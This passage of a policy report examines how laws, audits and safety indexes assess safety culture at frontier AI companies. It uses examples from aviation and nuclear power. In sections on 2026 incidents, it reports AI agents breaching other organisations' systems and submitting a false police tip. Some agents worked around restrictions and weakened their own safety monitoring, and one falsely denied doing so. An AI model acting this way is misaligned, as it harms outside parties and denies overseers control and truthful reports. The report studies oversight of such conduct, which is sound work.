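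| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, as one sign of a healthy culture | Protection for staff who handle serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No section on this | Much as in California |
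| Audits | Outside assurance "as appropriate" | None | None | Independent audit every year |
| Staff training | No set syllabus or test | None | None | None |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its safety chapter concerns what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Companies may ignore the code and show that they comply with the AI Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

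The code is the only one of the four to address culture directly. Its Measure 8.3 commits companies to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what that looks like:

1. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can challenge decisions about serious risks.
3. Incentives and independence discourage the people who assess risks from taking too many.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
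5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities.

Several of these concern what people do rather than what the company documents, but they are only examples, and the list ends with "and/or", so a company can choose which ones to show. Sending staff a yearly notice is far easier than getting them to challenge a decision. The surveys could be useful, though less so if managers coach staff for them. The measure resembles Norway's petroleum clause, which officials found helpful for starting conversations but avoided using as a basis for orders.

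Other parts of the code are easier to check. For example, the code presumes that a company satisfies Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, if a board committee or independent body oversees serious risks, executives who run research or products are responsible for managing them, another executive without such a role monitors them, and somebody reports to the board or a similar body on whether the safeguards are adequate. A company that releases a model without using an independent outside evaluator has to justify this to the regulator.

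California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

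The law's protection for whistleblowers is fairly strong. It covers warnings about serious dangers even if nobody has broken the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

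SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not specify who investigates a complaint, so a company could send it to the department accused, as Chubu Electric did.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules on documents but leaves out those on whistleblowers. It raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this office can write further rules, including on what companies must publish after an incident.

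**Illinois.** From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version passed by the state Senate, bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the result. These rules stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year because it chooses and pays the auditor itself, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. This version also doesn't require anyone to repeat a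 sample of the auditor's work.

The auditor will mostly compare the company with its own promises. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards", which can be weak. All three states also let a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. An auditor could correctly find a company in full compliance with a weakened framework without the public being any safer.

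It is also unclear whether the Illinois auditor must check that staff can raise concerns. In the Senate's version, the audit covers the section on frameworks, but the whistleblower rules are in a separate section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit in the final law more broadly, as covering the act's obligations.

Levi and colleagues are lawyers at Skadden, which advises companies on such laws. They recommend audit regimes that "minimize disruption" to the business, and suggest a trial audit before the law requires a real one. This is ordinary legal advice, and a trial audit may well uncover faults, but Michael Power would also expect a company to make itself auditable in this way.

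### No training standard

Staff at frontier AI developers do not have to meet any external training standard comparable to those for pilots or reactor operators. Nobody needs a licence to approve a model's release, and no regulator requires engineers to practise objecting to a release.

The nearest equivalent is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary and meant to contribute to a European technical standard. According to the text in AGORA, organisations should tailor AI security training to each person's role and keep all staff informed about new threats. This training covers attacks on AI systems rather than disagreements with a manager. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also required companies to ensure staff had enough "AI literacy", but it set no syllabus or test.

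### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that go well beyond what Illinois requires. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its unreleased models and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level requires the company to give auditors more access, so that they take less on trust.

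| Level | Time | What the company opens up | How auditors examine decisions | What they can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system to query, an organisation chart, some internal documents | Read the documents and ask key staff who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
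| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents | Compare release checklists and escalation logs with what staff in several departments say | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Review major decisions as the company makes them, and assess safety culture across departments | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
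| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, and facilities and staff at short notice | Send several independent teams, inspect without warning, and offer rewards to whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

The difference between the first two levels matters most for safety culture. Suppose a company's policy lets its safety team block a model's release. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and confirm that the team exists. An AAL-2 auditor would pick one release, ask for the checklist and the record of any objections, and interview people from safety, security and product separately about how the company reached its decision. If the safety team had objected and an executive had overruled it, the AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of finding out.

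Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value", so an AAL-1 audit has the main weakness of ordinary audits, which is that it cannot detect decoupling. Even an AAL-2 auditor would struggle to find an objection that a junior engineer never voiced, because it would not appear in any log. An AAL-3 auditor who reads internal messages might notice that certain people never disagree with their superiors. But staff who know that an auditor reads their messages may have their frankest arguments in person.

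The paper also warns against auditing what is easiest to see instead of what is most dangerous. It describes four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company changes the settings after the audit, for example by giving a model access to new tools.
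- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public service is secure, but the systems that store the model are not.

Officials at Muan airport made a similar mistake with the antenna and its concrete base.

The estimated cost is modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year, but stress that these are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading companies move to AAL-2 soon. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for an AAL-3 audit. They also want an official body to check the auditors, as the United States has for financial audits.

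Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, and these organisations could gain from demand for audits. The proposal's levels describe how much an auditor should be able to find out, but those above the first are untested. Nobody has planted a known fault in a developer's organisation to see whether an auditor would find it.

### Audits since January 2026

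Brundage and colleagues reported that early AAL-1 pilots had taken place, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. It is not clear whether any developer has had an AAL-2 audit since.

Outsiders have tested AI models more than they have examined the companies that build them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, praised OpenAI for its external testing and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. But it found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". It urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit, and Meta to set up some way of auditing its framework.

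Testers can find that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but learning what happened when an employee pointed this out requires an audit of the company. The companies' own rules leave some doubt about whether they would act on such a warning. FLI's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. An adviser whom leaders can overrule, like a copilot, may still be very useful, but only if the leaders hear the advice and take it seriously.

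### The safety index

FLI's summer 2026 index is the broadest public comparison of how developers treat internal criticism. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One of the index's six domains, governance and accountability, covers company structure, the openness and quality of whistleblowing policies, and "reporting culture".

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
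| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Meta shows the clearest gap between policy and practice. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak up is likely to pay more attention to how the company treated its last critic than to the policy.

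The grades are less informative about what happens inside the other companies. The reviewers worked from public material and a questionnaire that five companies filled in themselves (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). They had no anonymous survey of employees, so the index measures safety climate only indirectly. The questionnaire included 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, which a company's lawyers can answer accurately without knowing whether employees trust the policy.

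A lack of bad news can also count in a company's favour. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in its notes on Anthropic's reporting culture, recorded that the company had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and endorsed SB 53, and that no whistleblowing or retaliation cases had become public since that summer. One would expect no public cases if staff could raise problems safely, but also if they were afraid to. Hamaoka, too, had no public whistleblowing case before Chubu admitted what its staff had done.

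Low grades, by contrast, can understate what a company does. Chinese companies may handle complaints in ways they do not publish, and a company that ignores the questionnaire gives reviewers little evidence. FLI still has reason to mark them down, because an employee can hardly use a reporting channel that the company does not tell anyone about.

The scoring also involves a good deal of judgement, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI publishes only the averages. One indicator, in another domain, is whether the company answered FLI's questionnaire. The gap between a B and an F probably reflects a real difference in what the companies disclose, but a C and a C− are too close for the difference to mean much.

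### What employees have said

Some employees have described the pressure inside AI companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

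In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Those still working at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws concern illegal acts and no law yet covered many of the risks from AI. California's law now protects warnings about dangers as well as crimes, but not warnings to journalists.

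Testimony of this kind is valuable because it comes from people who saw decisions that outsiders did not. It is also selective, because people who resign in protest are unhappier than those who stay, and those who stay may own shares or be reluctant to criticise their employer. A few statements cannot establish how most employees feel, or whether Anthropic's staff find it easier to object than OpenAI's. The anonymous surveys suggested by the EU code would be better evidence, particularly if an outsider ran them and published the results.

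### How the companies handled the agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) from several companies took unintended actions on other organisations' systems. The companies' responses are some of the best evidence of how they behave in practice, because they had to decide what to do about real and embarrassing events.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

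In July one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

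A delay may mean that a company failed to notice what its agent did, in which case it needs better monitoring. It may also mean that employees noticed quickly but managers or lawyers held the news back, which is closer to the problem at Chubu. The dates of the Medicare case do not show which happened at OpenAI, and the Philadelphia police complained about both detection and reporting. To find out, an investigator would have to ask who first noticed, whom that person told and what happened next.

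The state laws would probably not have made either company report sooner. California counts an event as a critical safety incident if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A minor data breach and a discarded tip do not seem to meet this definition. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

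The EU code comes closer, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the company is the first to judge whether a breach is serious, and it reports to the EU's AI Office, not to the organisation whose system its agent entered. All these deadlines also start only when the company learns of the event, or learns enough to suspect it, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report.

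OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. This behaviour is closer to the deception that the state laws describe, but the developer would still not have to report it unless it concluded that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

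European officials are now looking into the companies' conduct. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account that month of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers think that an exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission may have no power over some of the work in which agents have got out of control.

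### The companies' side

The public knows about many of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A company that published nothing would have looked better that month, but a high count can reflect honesty as much as carelessness, as it can with error reports in hospitals. Punishing the companies that report most would discourage the others from reporting.

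Anthropic described its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and admitted that in most of them the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This changes daily work and not just a document, though outsiders cannot independently check that staff keep to it.

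Both companies have also supported some regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has backed the emerging state laws as the basis for a national standard. Companies may support such laws because they already come close to complying, or because they prefer one set of rules to many. FLI's reviewers were sceptical, and urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

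Anthropic made the largest voluntary sacrifice by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable.

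The training delay may have very little effect on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay matters more as evidence about culture, at least on Schein's view that employees take their cue from their leaders. Anthropic acted without an order from a regulator, whereas Korean Air changed course only after crashes and Philadelphia Electric only after a forced shutdown.

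But Anthropic had weakened its written commitments to pause earlier that year, and FLI had criticised it for doing so only months before the six-week delay in training. Anthropic acted better on this occasion than its written policy required, but no outsider can hold it to a delay that it chose freely and can end when it likes. The company's leaders also announced the decision themselves, so it is little evidence of how the company would have responded if a junior engineer had asked for the same delay.

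## Which findings carry over to AI developers

In other industries, outside pressure seemed to change practice mostly where some of seven conditions held. Frontier AI developers partly meet several of them.

| Condition | Where it seemed to matter | At AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A penalty that leaders fear | Korean Air, Peach Bottom | State fines are small, but losing customers or the EU market would hurt |
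| Outsiders who watch the work | Peach Bottom | Beginning, mainly to study models |
| Auditors whom the client neither chooses nor pays | Gujarat | Companies still choose their evaluators |
| A route for warnings that bypasses managers | Hamaoka | Several companies promise one, but staff dispute how well warnings fare |
| An agreed standard of good practice | US nuclear plants | Weak for judging models, better for judging how people make decisions |
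| Frequent feedback from small failures | Supervisors' weekly feedback in Zohar's experiment | Much more since AI agents began causing incidents |
| Changed leadership | Korean Air, Peach Bottom | Hard for outsiders to bring about |

### Pressure on leaders

The largest single fine under California's law is only about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to most of the law's duties. The European Commission's power to order a recall is closer to the power to ground an airline.

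Customers and insurers may apply more pressure than either. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, makes this case in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Large firms could refuse to buy an unaudited model, and insurers could refuse to cover it. Peach Bottom's insurer applied this kind of pressure when it demanded every confidential assessment. But as Brundage and colleagues note, some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, so they can't press a company by threatening to withdraw that cover.

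OpenAI has already responded to pressure. In the summer of 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a software company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators more access, and the company later signed agreements with four of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments in a White House accord. California's attorney general sued the company around the same time, alleging a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. As at Korean Air, the pressures came too close together to tell which one worked.

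Outsiders such as regulators will find it easier to change who takes part in an AI company's decisions than who runs the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored zero on the criterion of having a senior executive in charge of risk. OpenAI scored well for a board committee that can reverse executives' decisions, but its policy also let executives decide without consulting their safety advisers.

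### Access and independence

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. Evaluators have since come closer to making one. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in. Under new agreements, evaluators can see source code, unreleased models and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

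One of the four, Apollo Research, will send six specialists to OpenAI for four months, according to The Geek's Russian report *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. They will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. People who spend months beside a team may also learn how it treats warnings, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom, but the tasks OpenAI has described do not include reporting on this.

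AI developers should be easier to audit than airlines in one respect, because much of their work leaves dated messages, code changes and test logs. An auditor can often use these to reconstruct who knew what and when, unless people settled the matter in person.

The evaluators are less independent than Gujarat's auditors became. OpenAI chose them, and The Geek reports that it can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons. It can also have confidential data and some evidence removed from Apollo's two public reports, but it cannot suppress a conclusion just because it is unfavourable. That limit is stronger than the industry's written promises, since none of the 12 company policies that Stelling and colleagues scored included a commitment not to interfere with outside findings. Even so, evaluators who want access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms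 with the company.

Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat experiment provides some of the best evidence available, but it tested several changes at once. Only a handful of organisations evaluate AI systems, and several specialise in different risks, so assigning evaluators at random would be difficult for now.

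### What hierarchy means in these companies

The documented cases at AI developers mostly involve people who did speak up, unlike those at Crossair and Lubbock, where a junior stayed silent or gave up after one refusal. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees wrote to top executives months before OpenAI's agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. The employees warned that staff were not monitoring the newest models properly during testing, and the executives ignored them. These employees had already gone past their managers, so a course in speaking up would have added little. Their experience is closer to that of the checkers at Chubu Electric, whose accurate comments changed nothing.

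Release dates can discourage objections even where rank does not. An engineer who readily contradicts a vice-president about a technical detail may still hesitate to delay a launch. In May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of their safety bar for releases that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). That same month, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after squeezing its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post account in which safety staff felt pressed to meet the launch date and received invitations to the launch party before testing began. One said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a member of the testing team said that staff had completed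 all the tests, though on a compressed schedule.

Safety researchers also need enough resources to find problems. Jan Leike said after leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Researchers who are free to report problems may still be unable to run the experiments that would reveal them.

Secrecy rules may be the strongest restraint, because they limit what staff can tell outsiders. The 2024 open letter from AI company employees asked developers to drop non-disparagement agreements and create an anonymous way to reach the board. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" (Techopedia, *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*). In autumn 2026 it fired three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

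The three fired OpenAI employees say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the remaining staff will probably say as little as possible to evaluators unless they know exactly what they may tell them.

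Deference to founders and the effect of employee equity are harder to document. Founders often have more power than an ordinary chief executive, but that does not show that their staff are afraid to disagree. Employees with shares may lose money if a release is delayed, though they would also lose money if the release led to a disaster.

Some employees are also unusually free to object. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that companies compete fiercely for leading AI experts, and that these experts do change jobs when they think an employer is not serious about safety. A copilot with a mortgage and only one possible employer has more to lose by objecting. But when a critic leaves, the company has one fewer person who might object to the next release.

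Most of these cases concern OpenAI, perhaps partly because its staff talk to journalists more. The cases also come only from people who spoke, so they cannot show how many others kept quiet. A survey could give a rough idea of that number. Brundage and colleagues recount that in a survey at Boeing, 39 per cent of the employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf said they felt undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

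Written promises are a poor substitute for such a survey. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's policy 75 per cent for protecting people who speak up, and OpenAI's 25 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who looked at more than the policy, later rated OpenAI well above xAI for governance.

### Standards and small failures

INPO's assessors could tell a control-room crew what good work looked like because they had run reactors themselves. Nobody has comparable experience of making an advanced AI model safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says the problem gets worse when evaluators test several agents working together instead of a single model.

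AI developers have more to borrow on governance, or how companies make decisions, than on risk analysis. The typical company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 20 per cent for governance, but a company that adopted the industry's best commitment on each point would score 75 per cent. For risk analysis, it would score only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt known methods of governance now, while some methods of risk analysis still have to be invented. However, they assumed in their scoring that practices from other industries suit AI, so the scores can't prove that those practices do.

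Feedback used to be the weakest condition. A pilot who makes a mistake may die of it, and a nurse may watch a patient suffer, but an AI engineer's mistake usually harms strangers, perhaps years later. The agent incidents have changed this somewhat. In its lawsuit, California alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". A developer could count such incidents and record how long staff took to notice each one, as Hopkins wants drillers to do with kicks in a well.

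Small failures are useful only if they resemble the feared disaster. An agent that gets around a restriction today is a plausible precursor of a more capable one that nobody can stop, but it is almost no evidence of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A company that concentrated on agent incidents could end up like the Norwegian passenger ships, with fewer small failures but no less risk of a large one.

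### An audit of one release

Suppose a company launches a model on 20 May. Its policy requires a safety team to test whether the model can help with serious cyberattacks, an advisory group to review the results, and a named executive to decide. In June an outside auditor picks this release at random from those of the past year and asks three questions.

| | Question | Evidence that would answer it | How the company could fake it |
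| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Who could stop this release, on what grounds, and did they have the results before deciding? | The policy in force that day, test reports, the signed decision | Rewrite the policy just before launch, or write the reports afterwards and backdate them |
| Practice | Could a bad result have changed the decision? | Test dates against the launch date, raw test logs, messages about problems, separate interviews with testers, managers and advisers | Hold the real discussion in person, then stage a meeting for the record |
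| Assumptions | What do staff expect to happen to someone who delays a launch? | Confidential interviews with current and former staff, and the later careers of people who objected | Coach staff, offer hand-picked interviewees, or promote one well-known critic |

According to the file, the tests ran from 12 to 18 May, the report recorded a pass, the advisory group approved it on the 19th, and the executive signed the same day. An auditor who checked only these records would find full compliance, and some real audits may stop at about this point. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

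The auditor examines practice by tracing the decision. In the message logs, a tester wrote on 16 May that the model had done better at one attack than expected, and asked for another week. A manager replied that the result was within the margin of error. The auditor asks each member of the advisory group separately whether they knew about this exchange. If none of them did, the manager did not pass the warning on to them, and they approved a summary that left it out. The manager may have been right, but under the policy the group was responsible for making that judgement.

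The auditor then asks the tester why they did not go to the group directly. The tester might say that they accepted the manager's explanation, that they did not know they could, or that nobody had ever moved a launch date. Only the last answer suggests a shared assumption, and one person's opinion is not enough to establish one. The auditor would need to hear something similar from people in other teams who had not discussed it with each other, and check whether any launch date had moved.

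An auditor can partly guard against each way of faking the evidence. The auditor can take records directly from the company's systems, as Japan's nuclear regulator did in effect when it asked for contractors' original reports. The auditor can also wait until after a release to select it for review, which makes staging harder because the company would have to stage every release. Finally, the auditor can choose interviewees from the payroll and include former employees.

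A record of releases with no delays is difficult to interpret. If honest testing would delay one release in five, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of no delays in ten releases (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a pace of one major model release every 110 days, at which ten releases would take about three years.

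The auditor could get a quicker answer by planting a fault. With the board's agreement, they could add a false result just above the limit to the test data and see whether it reached the executive before launch. Engineers at large internet companies already do something similar when they deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether it keeps working. Staff could not easily fake their response to a test they did not know about. But they might trust the auditor less afterwards, so the board should tell them in advance that such tests happen and promise not to punish anyone who fails one.

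### What a training standard could contain

Evidence from other industries supports some possible parts of a training standard for AI staff better than others.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers, product managers and executives train together, then hold briefings before each release | Deaths fell more in veterans' hospitals that trained whole surgical teams | The hospitals trained first may have been the readiest to improve |
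| Juniors practise objecting to an actor who plays an executive and refuses the first time | Crew resource management (CRM) courses changed behaviour on average | Few studies watched juniors challenge a senior's mistake |
| Managers get regular figures on how often they discuss safety with staff | In Zohar's experiment, safer habits were still in place five months later | Nobody has tried it with software teams |
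| Staff rehearse stopping an agent that has left its test environment | Crews at Guam and Muan met emergencies that their training had not covered | Practice might not have saved either flight |
| Outsiders set the final exercise and keep it secret beforehand | Korean Air's pilots passed checks that they had already practised | Few outsiders could write a realistic one |

The second requirement should also apply to executives. Junior staff can learn to repeat an objection, but the two OpenAI employees who wrote to their leaders needed someone to act on what they wrote. Examiners could therefore also use the exercise to score how the real executives respond when a tester asks for another week.

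Companies already accept some compulsory training and practice. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy required periodic training in information security and that NVIDIA's policy committed it to regular safety drills. Neither commitment shows how well staff perform.

Kroll and colleagues describe another exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This lets people voice doubts without appearing disloyal. It takes little time and would suit the week before testing begins, when the developer can still change the launch date. Appointing a devil's advocate is less promising. Kroll and colleagues report that in experiments this had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent was not sincere.

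### Whether other industries are a fair guide

The argument for applying findings from other industries to AI developers rests on how accidents happen. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety depends on how people, institutions and technology interact, so nobody can make a system safe by working on the model alone. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, notes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling, and concludes that AI auditors must also consider culture. On this view, it matters little that AI is a new technology, because managers can suppress safety warnings about a model as easily as warnings about older equipment.

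Sceptics can point to the lack of mature standards to audit against, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe. It matters less for the audit described above, because the auditor can find out whether a warning reached the advisory group without knowing how dangerous the model is. But the auditor still has to recognise which warnings matter, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from Boeing's history that overseers who lack technical expertise risk approving decisions without scrutinising them.

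Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation groups and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. An annual audit may also be out of date soon after it ends at companies that release a major model every few months.

Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as part of the answer. Internal auditors work inside a company but report to its board, not to the managers they check, so the company can show them secrets that it would keep from outsiders. The paper divides their work into three levels:

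- **Model-level audits** check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. They cost the most, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest.
- **System-level audits** check whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use.
- **Governance-level audits** check who can approve, stop or override a release. They are the cheapest, need the least AI expertise and stay valid longest.

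Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists. This would ease the shortage, since people who have audited banks or refineries could do much of the governance work. But governance can also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments between February and August 2025. An auditor would have to look again whenever a company changed its rules on releases, rather than wait for the next annual visit.

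Independence is a bigger worry, because internal auditors are employees, as BP's and Chubu's were. Having them report to the board helps only if the board wants to hear bad news. Internal auditors could find more than outsiders, but outsiders should still repeat a sample of the internal audits.

Kroll and colleagues make a more basic objection, warning against treating safety culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that culture grows out of a company's history, incentives and distribution of power. Training, documents and official critics can help people who already have the authority to act, but where people lack that authority, these measures may become rituals that reassure everyone. The most important factor is whether leaders have agreed in advance that a certain kind of warning will settle the matter, so that staff do not have to win the argument each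 time.

Kroll and colleagues argue against relying on courses and checklists alone, but they say that some team training can substantially improve safety, and that regulation may have to bind a company where safety conflicts with its interests. They also describe a practice from the software industry that meets their own test. Engineers who keep large internet services running agree with managers on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service promises to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the company delays new features. Leaders can usually overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

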